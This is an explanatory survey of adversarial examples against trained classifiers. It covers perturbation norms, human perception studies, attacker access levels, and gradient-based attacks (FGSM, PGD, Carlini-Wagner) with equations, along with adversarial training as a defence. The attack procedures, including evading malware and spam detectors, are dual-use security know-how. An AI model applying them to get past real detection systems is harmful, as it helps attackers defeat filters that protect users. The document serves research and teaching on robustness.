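# Adversarial examples against trained classifiers: small targeted changes, transfer between models, and the limits outside images

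## Classifiers, adversarial examples and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a trained classifier gives a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) show a picture of a robin that the image classifier VGG-19 recognises with 98.23% confidence. When they shift each pixel by no more than 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, VGG-19 misclassifies the bird. Researchers have also built adversarial examples against spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and financial models. Many of these inputs also fool models that the attacker has had no access to, so keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect.

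### From input vector to loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the list holds 28 × 28 = 784 pixel brightnesses, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. For a spam filter, the list may hold a count for each word in a vocabulary. The classifier computes one score per class from x, and its output f(x) is the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the classifier's parameters θ, which in a neural network are mostly the weights on its connections.

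Most neural networks turn their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two classes, a single score g(x) is enough. For example, a malware detector might classify a file as malicious when g(x) is positive and legitimate when it is negative.

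The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training lowers the average loss over a large set of labelled examples. At each step, the training program holds the inputs fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, which measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input x. This input gradient has one entry per pixel or feature and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

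The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. The gradient with respect to the weights is x, and the gradient with respect to the input is w, which is the same at every input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a linear detector of malicious PDF files that works from keyword counts. Because the input gradient was constant, their attack raised the count of one heavily weighted keyword (usually /Linearized) to the maximum they had set for it, then moved on to the next.

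### The formal definition

Take an input x with correct label y, and suppose that f(x) = y. A perturbation r is a vector of the same length as x. The sum x + r is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. ‖r‖ ≤ ε, where ‖r‖ is some measure of the size of r and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest permissible change.
2. x + r is still a legal input. For an image, every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
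3. f(x + r) ≠ y in an untargeted attack, or f(x + r) = t in a targeted attack, where t is the target class, a wrong class that the attacker has picked beforehand.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, but matters a good deal when there are a thousand. In *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) have the untargeted attacker maximise the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one, so the search moves towards whichever wrong class is nearest. A targeted attack has to reach the region of the target class t, which may be farther away than the perturbation budget allows. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used only untargeted attacks in a comparison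 across 181 image models because they are easier to carry out. The older security literature often uses "targeted" for an attack on particular users or samples, so Biggio and Roli prefer the terms error-specific and error-generic.

Using a budget also assumes that y is still the correct label for x + r, which the three conditions do not state. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the classifier would be correct to answer "cat". It is a separate question whether bounding a norm preserves the meaning of an input.

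One can search for r in two ways. The first is to look for the smallest r that makes f(x + r) equal to a chosen label, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". The second is to fix the budget ε and look for the r within it that misleads the classifier most strongly. Biggio and Roli favour the second for judging security, and they consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Their case is good, because an input that only just crosses the boundary between two classes stops working once the operator adjusts the threshold a little, and a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary. The smallest perturbation is still a useful measure of a model's sensitivity. Raising ε step by step gives a curve of accuracy against budget, and the classifier that is most accurate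 at ε = 0 may lose accuracy fastest.

### Errors, noise, nonsense and poisoned data

A classifier that makes few ordinary errors, meaning wrong answers to inputs that nobody has tampered with, can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified none of its training images and 1.54% of new ones. Perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

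Random noise of that size has far less effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 1.5 times the size of those perturbations, caused the same network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. At a standard deviation of 1, a person can hardly read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely hits. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still have no resistance to a deliberate search for adversarial examples.

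Classifiers may also give a confident label to an input that means nothing to a person, such as a patch of static. Such an input falls outside the definition of an adversarial example because it has no correct label and wasn't made by changing an original x, though the two phenomena probably share a cause. Biggio and colleagues explain that a classifier's score typically estimates the probability of a label given the input, not how likely the input itself is. Where there are no training data, little constrains the score. Their attack could move inputs into such regions. When they used it to make a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, the resulting images only weakly resembled a 7. After they added a term that rewards closeness to known examples of the other class, the images looked like a mixture of the two digits.

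*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, separates attacks during training from attacks after deployment. Poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the model learns bad parameters. Making adversarial examples, which the taxonomy calls evasion, changes only the inputs to a trained model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does both, planting a pattern during training and later adding it to inputs to trigger the error.

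### Levels of access

How an attacker finds r depends on what the attacker can get from the victim model, the model under attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none, with a range of grey-box attacks in between. Their black-box category covers situations that differ a great deal in practice, so four levels of access are more useful for following the attacks.

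At the first level, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient exactly. Few outsiders have this access, but defenders still test under it to see the worst that could happen.

At the second level, the attacker can submit inputs and read the victim's class scores. Changing one pixel value slightly and measuring the change in the scores gives an estimate of one entry of the input gradient. Naively repeating this for every entry takes 784 queries beyond the first to estimate a single gradient for a 784-pixel digit, and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

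At the third level, the model returns only the winning label. Most small changes to the input leave that label unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack, the first method for this setting, takes random steps along the decision boundary, the surface where the label flips, and discards the steps that fail. Later methods for both kinds of query-based attack need far fewer queries, and recent ones usually need under 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

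At the fourth level, the attacker has no contact with the victim model before the attack. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they hold, then submits the finished input, hoping it also fools the victim. This is called a transfer attack. The NIST taxonomy's discussion of transferability also includes methods that first query the victim to train the surrogate, but those fall outside the fourth level as defined here because they involve prior contact.

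Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat because model owners keep their parameters secret and can limit the rate of queries. Secrecy is a sound reason for commercial models, but not for models whose parameters are public. Rate limits are a weaker reason, because a limit has to be tight to stop an attack that needs only a few hundred queries.

An attacker who has no contact with a classifier can still know something about it. Biggio and Roli call black-box attacks "zero knowledge", but they note that the attacker still knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on, and must have some idea of which features matter. For instance, code that never runs makes no difference to a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Real attackers may also not use optimisation at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a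 study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

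min over θ of E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). The inner maximum is an untargeted attack with budget ε, and the outer minimum is training on the examples it produces. In practice, the program alternates between taking a few steps along the input gradient to find r and taking one step against the parameter gradient at x + r, using the correct label y.

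Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training uses an attack to approximate it, and the outcome depends on that attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks during training produce more resistant models, and they list adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up. The other two are meant to provide guarantees, one by averaging predictions over random noise and the other by formal verification. Many other published defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them.

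Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Fenaux and colleagues assembled a collection of models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. On unaltered images, the undefended models average 94.02% accuracy and the defended ones 87.72%. This gap is only a rough guide to the effect of adversarial training, because the two groups come from different sources and the defended group mixes several kinds of defence. Accuracy does not always fall. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network and brought its ordinary test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method. They saw this gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images.

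### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace the beginnings of the field to spam filtering. They mention still earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints misled biometric systems, and Vassilev and colleagues date early instances of evasion to 1988 work by Kearns and Li. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a contest with an adversary who alters messages to get them through, and assumed that the adversary knows the filter perfectly. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about an unknown classifier to defeat it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, they studied padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Access already made a difference in these attacks, as Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian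 poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that they found passive attacks, which add random or common words without feedback from the filter, did not work against a naive Bayes filter, a simple type that weighs each word separately.

By 2010 the weakness of linear filters was well known, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attack. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They credited the nonlinearity, but the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. That same year, both men joined Biggio and colleagues in the paper on evasion at test time (dated 2017 in the online copy), which used an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's own score. The attack could only add keywords, because removing objects tends to corrupt a PDF.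 Five to ten additions nearly always defeated a linear detector, while a nonlinear one took more. Small neural networks seemed the most robust, but chiefly because their scores are almost flat far from the boundary, so the attack had no gradient to follow. Adding the extra term that pulls towards legitimate files made the attack succeed against them much more often.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in 2013 while trying to understand what deep image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label and, according to Biggio and Roli, expected to see visible changes to the background or the objects themselves. Instead, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to relabel correctly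 classified photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel, and magnified the differences tenfold to display them.

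## What counts as a small or imperceptible change

The average distortion in the ostrich experiment is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Other researchers limit how many pixels change, or how much any single pixel can change. A perturbation can be small by one of these measures and large by another, and none directly measures whether a person would notice it.

### Three norms on four pixels

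Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms that most of the literature uses for the size of a perturbation r:

- L0 is the number of entries of r that are not zero. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if its red, green or blue value differs.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
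- L∞, or the max norm, is the largest absolute change in any one entry.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with brightnesses 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. An attacker raises the first to 0.23 and lowers the third to 0.46, so the perturbation is r = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0). Then L0 = 2, L2 = √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and L∞ = 0.04. If the attacker had instead added 0.03 to all four pixels, the norms would be L0 = 4, L2 = 0.06 and L∞ = 0.03. The second perturbation is larger than the first when measured by L0 or L2, but smaller when measured by L∞.

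L2 and L∞ both come from the formula ‖r‖p = (Σ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 2 for L2 and p growing without limit for L∞. L0 isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the number of changed pixels the same. An attack limited by L0 can change a few pixels drastically, while one limited by L∞ can change every pixel slightly.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this budget for CIFAR-10, as is common. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

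If every value changes by the full 8 levels, the L2 norm of the perturbation is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. A faint texture over the whole picture and one glaring dot are therefore almost the same size by L2, but their L∞ norms are 0.03 and 1, respectively.

The max-norm budget goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if no pixel value differs by more than that. Their best-known perturbation makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon, and it is about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each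 pixel, a change nobody could see.

This argument doesn't cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest step. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. They justified it on different grounds, that each pixel of a digit roughly records ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Keeping an image recognizable is a weaker requirement than making the change invisible, and many later budgets meet only the weaker one.

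### Where the norm and the eye disagree

A perturbation with a large norm may be hard to see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. If a 224 × 224 greyscale picture is black on the left and white on the right, the shift changes one column of 224 pixels from one extreme to the other, which gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 15. Changing every pixel by the full 8/255 limit would give an L2 norm of only about 7. Few people would notice the shift unless they could flick between the two versions.

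Small changes can also be easy to notice, mostly where a picture is smooth or dark. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) give the example of texture added to a uniform background such as sky. The same texture is much harder to see over grass or fur. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a small perturbation can also look larger than it is in dark regions.

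Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019). Each participant started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different. The perturbations included two standard attacks and eight artificial patterns. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks.

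If people judged change by some norm, they would start to notice every perturbation of a picture at the same value of that norm. In the cat picture, the median participant noticed a change to a small central rectangle at 35 levels out of 255, but a change to a much larger square at 12. Position also mattered: when Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values, the median was 62 levels for scattered points and 37 for points around the cat's eyes. This second comparison rules out every p-norm, because two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have equal norms whatever p is.

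For the macaw picture, participants noticed a gradient-based attack at a median L2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, and a uniform shift of all values towards mid-grey at about 4,402. These norms are equivalent to changing each of the picture's 268,203 values by roughly 2 levels for the attack and 8.5 for the shift. An attack that used most of the usual 8-level budget would therefore have been visible to most of these participants on this picture. However, they had an advantage over a real inspector because they saw the original first and could return to it.

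### People shown adversarial images

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations mislead people, which is a separate question from whether people notice them. Their 38 participants saw a picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks together, each behind a layer that imitates the blur of the eye. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual one.

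To test whether the perturbations caused errors merely by degrading the picture, Elsayed and colleagues made control images by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it. This preserves the perturbation's norms but breaks its alignment with the picture. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial images than on these controls for 22 of 35 participants in the cat and dog sessions, 16 of 24 in the spider and snake sessions, and 23 of 32 in the broccoli and cabbage sessions. In a further test, the picture showed neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. People chose the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

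Elsayed and colleagues made these perturbations large enough to notice, and they call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible by definition. People with unlimited time still generally named the right object. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later gave 50 people the cat and dog task without a time limit. The participants misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of controls, so the perturbations may have worked partly by covering details that people needed.

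Veerabadran and colleagues then tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, again with no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the most informative version, with 389 participants, one copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", while the original picture showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. The same pair appeared with both the "cat" and the "truck" question, so a habit of choosing the more distorted copy could not explain the result.

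When pixels could change by at most 2 levels, people made the choice the perturbation predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials. The human bias grew as larger changes were allowed, and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points across all four sizes. Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when asked to name what a single altered picture showed.

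On average over several hundred people, a change of 2 levels affected what they saw, so it isn't imperceptible if the word means having no effect at all. But the result doesn't contradict the usual claim that a viewer would overlook the change or take it for noise, because the main experiments measured forced choices between two copies, not whether anyone could detect the perturbation. An effect of 2 percentage points is also far too small to suggest that people and networks are similarly vulnerable.

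Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, even ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Many of the images in this dispute look plainly strange, so it has little bearing on small changes.

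### Does an attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They looked for a real product or system in which an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match must get past a copyright detector, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to match, and a malware author needs only a program that still works. Less visible changes may help attackers escape blame or avoid detection for longer, but attackers who can't manage them will use more visible ones.

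They add that an attacker who doesn't care which input is misclassified can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs make this easier. This attack would succeed about twice as often against the defended CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues collected as against the undefended ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument in the paper itself. He writes that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

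The main defence of small budgets is that they make classifiers easier to test. Testing a classifier on altered images requires knowing the correct label for each one. If no change within the budget can alter the true class, the original label still applies, and a program can score the classifier's answers on any number of altered images without human help. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this purpose, and say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-norm problem as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate.

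On this view, a good norm keeps different classes apart. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of a handwritten 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but has an L2 norm of 7. An L2 budget large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn that 7 into the 9. The two digits are 0.996 apart in L∞ distance, so an L∞ budget of 0.25 allows the noise but not the change from 7 to 9. Goodfellow cautions that noise spread over the whole image is a favourable example for L∞, and that L0 can do better in other cases.

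Even at 8/255, an altered image does not always fit its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model that withstood a standard set of attacks on 74% of CIFAR-10 images, a record at the time, and then showed people the altered images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image labelled "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that perturbations mislead people more readily when the attacked network has been trained to resist attack. So the test probably becomes less reliable as defences improve, and a model could get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that people reject.

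The reply is still good for research into how classifiers behave near known images. It gives little support to claims about security, because a classifier that resists changes within a small budget may not resist changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading MNIST defence that had withstood many attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3. They fooled it every time by changing only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a single random line across the digit also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

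### Patches, stickers and projected patterns

Some attackers limit the area they change but not how much they change each pixel within it. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a patch by Tom Brown and colleagues that makes a classifier label a scene as a toaster, and the patch itself looks somewhat like a toaster. Pixels within the patch may take any value, so an L∞ budget is not a useful measure of the change. Evtimov and colleagues put conspicuous markings on stop signs, and Sharif and colleagues designed glasses that mislead face recognition. Such objects have to work from different angles and in different light, which is harder with faint changes.

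Visible attacks are closer to what an attacker could do on a street, but cruder methods are also available. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone can knock over a stop sign or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and is more likely to succeed. A patch makes more sense when the attacker wants people nearby to notice only a sticker.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on systems that judge distance by matching points between pictures from two side-by-side cameras. A repeating pattern offers several matches that look equally good. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response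 such as braking. This is not strictly an adversarial example against a classifier, because the system was estimating depth. The regular stripes of a fence can also cause the error without an attacker.

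## How a perturbation is computed when the model is known

The software that trains a model can also compute its input gradient. It uses backpropagation, which works back from the loss through the network one layer at a time, and an attacker who has the parameters can continue the calculation one step further, to the pixels. The four methods described here, which date from 2013 to 2017, differ in how many gradients they use and in whether they look for the smallest perturbation or the most damaging one within a size limit.

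### Searching for the nearest image with another label

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the image nearest to x that the network would give a chosen label t:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The second condition applies to every pixel and confines the search to a box, hence the name box-constrained search. The first condition is harder to work with, because the label either changes or stays the same and gives no slope to follow. They replaced it with the loss for the target class, which falls smoothly as the network gives t a higher probability:

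minimise c‖r‖₂ + L(θ, x + r, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The constant c sets the penalty on larger perturbations. If c is large, the search keeps r small but may never reach t, whereas a small c lets it reach t with a larger change than it needed. The program therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces the label t. For each value it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and so can choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

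This procedure may miss the closest adversarial example because a neural network's loss isn't convex, which would mean it was shaped like a single bowl. If the loss were convex, the procedure would find the closest one exactly.

The method is targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can run it once for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image, but that takes 999 searches for a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Goodfellow and colleagues considered even one search too slow to be practical for adversarial training, and they proposed a method that needs much less computation.

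### One step along the sign of the gradient

Their fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient entry times the change in the pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.

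Suppose a picture has four pixels of brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, and the input gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −2.0). With ε = 0.03, the altered picture is (0.23, 0.47, 0.53, 0.87), and the loss rises by about 0.03 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.0) = 0.096. The second pixel changes as much as the fourth, although it adds only a twentieth as much to the loss, because the max norm lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

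In a targeted attack, the step goes down the loss for the target class instead of up the loss for the correct one:

r = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the untargeted step made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

The method worked less well on photographs. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested it on the network Inception v3 with 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A budget of 2 levels out of 255 halved the network's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32 levels reduced accuracy little further. Accuracy came close to zero only at 128 levels, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports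 error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 levels. A larger budget may help little because the gradient at x gives the best direction only at x, and the loss can curve long before a large step ends.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of one level, bringing every pixel back within the budget after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget instead of from x, and treated the method as a case of projected gradient descent, or PGD:

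x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 0.20 with a budget of 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.235, the projection returns it to 0.23. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

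For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they took 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel can reach the limit with steps left to reverse direction.

The targeted version uses the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step. Kurakin and colleagues set t to the class to which the network gave the lowest probability for the original image. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, while targeting the least likely class might cause a dog to be classified as an aeroplane. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applying this targeted step repeatedly caused errors on more than 99% of images.

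A search that always moves to increase the loss can get stuck at a low local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no run doing much better than the rest. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions from the image to them were nearly at right angles to one another. An image therefore has many different adversarial examples of about the same strength, and it hardly matters which one the search finds.

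"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). The paper allows that the loss may have isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use other information, and it is of little use if the gradient has vanished.

A single step may cause most of the loss in accuracy when the network is undefended. One step with a budget of 0.3 cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Extra steps matter more when testing a defence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so using only the one-step attack would overstate the network's robustness.

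### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest perturbation and changed what the program minimises:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · h(x + r)

h(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The zᵢ are the raw scores before the softmax function. If they are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, h is 2 − 0 = 2. h reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the objective stops improving at that point, while with κ = 5 it keeps improving until the target class leads by 5, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident error.

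Here c multiplies the classification term, so a larger c shifts the balance from staying close to the original input towards causing the desired misclassification. A binary search finds a suitable c, usually the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 gradient steps. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can again try every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original.

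They also found a neat way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Instead of searching over r, the program searches over a new variable v, with one entry per pixel, and sets

x + r = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every value of v gives a valid image and the optimiser needs no constraints. If out-of-range values were instead clipped inside the formula, the gradient would be zero for any pixel past its limit, and the optimiser would get no signal that moving the pixel back might help.

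The choice of h matters more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen target classes, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.35 using the usual loss and 3.47 using the difference of raw scores. Two candidates that compared probabilities instead of raw scores succeeded on only 44% of images. When a network is confident, the target's probability is almost zero and almost flat near the original image, then rises steeply near the boundary, while raw scores change much more evenly. For one probability-based objective, the slope was about a millionth at the original and a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c could suit the whole search.

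Using raw scores also let the Carlini-Wagner attack defeat defensive distillation, then a promising defence. Defensive distillation trains a second network to imitate the probabilities of a first, dividing the raw scores of both by a constant such as 100 before the softmax. After training, the second network omits the division, which makes its raw scores so large that every probability is practically 0 or 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The defence had reduced the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5% by removing the gradient they followed, but the adversarial examples still existed. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, and on MNIST the average L2 perturbation rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

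A search that penalises the max norm directly keeps reducing the largest entry of r while another grows, so Carlini and Wagner penalised every entry above a ceiling and lowered the ceiling by a tenth each round. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change had helped least, until the attack failed.

They compared the max-norm version with the two sign methods on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest budget at which each sign method worked. The table gives the success rate, followed by the largest change in any pixel value, averaged over successful attacks. A change of 0.004 is about one level out of 255.

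| Method | Any wrong class | Average target class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

A perturbation computed from a single gradient is enough to move an image out of its correct class, but it rarely moves the image into a particular other class, however large a perturbation is allowed. Taking repeated gradient steps removes most of this difference in success. The Carlini-Wagner attack was usually 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and max-norm attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

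### How small changes add up

It is not obvious why such small changes should be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that starts from a linear classifier with score g(x) = w·x + b. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. If every input moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, every term in the sum is positive. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by

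ε × m × n

The budget ε limits the change to each input separately, so the total shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, n, while no single change gets any larger. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is then zero, and for weights of equal size m the typical shift is ε × m × √n. A perturbation whose signs match those of the weights moves the score √n times as far.

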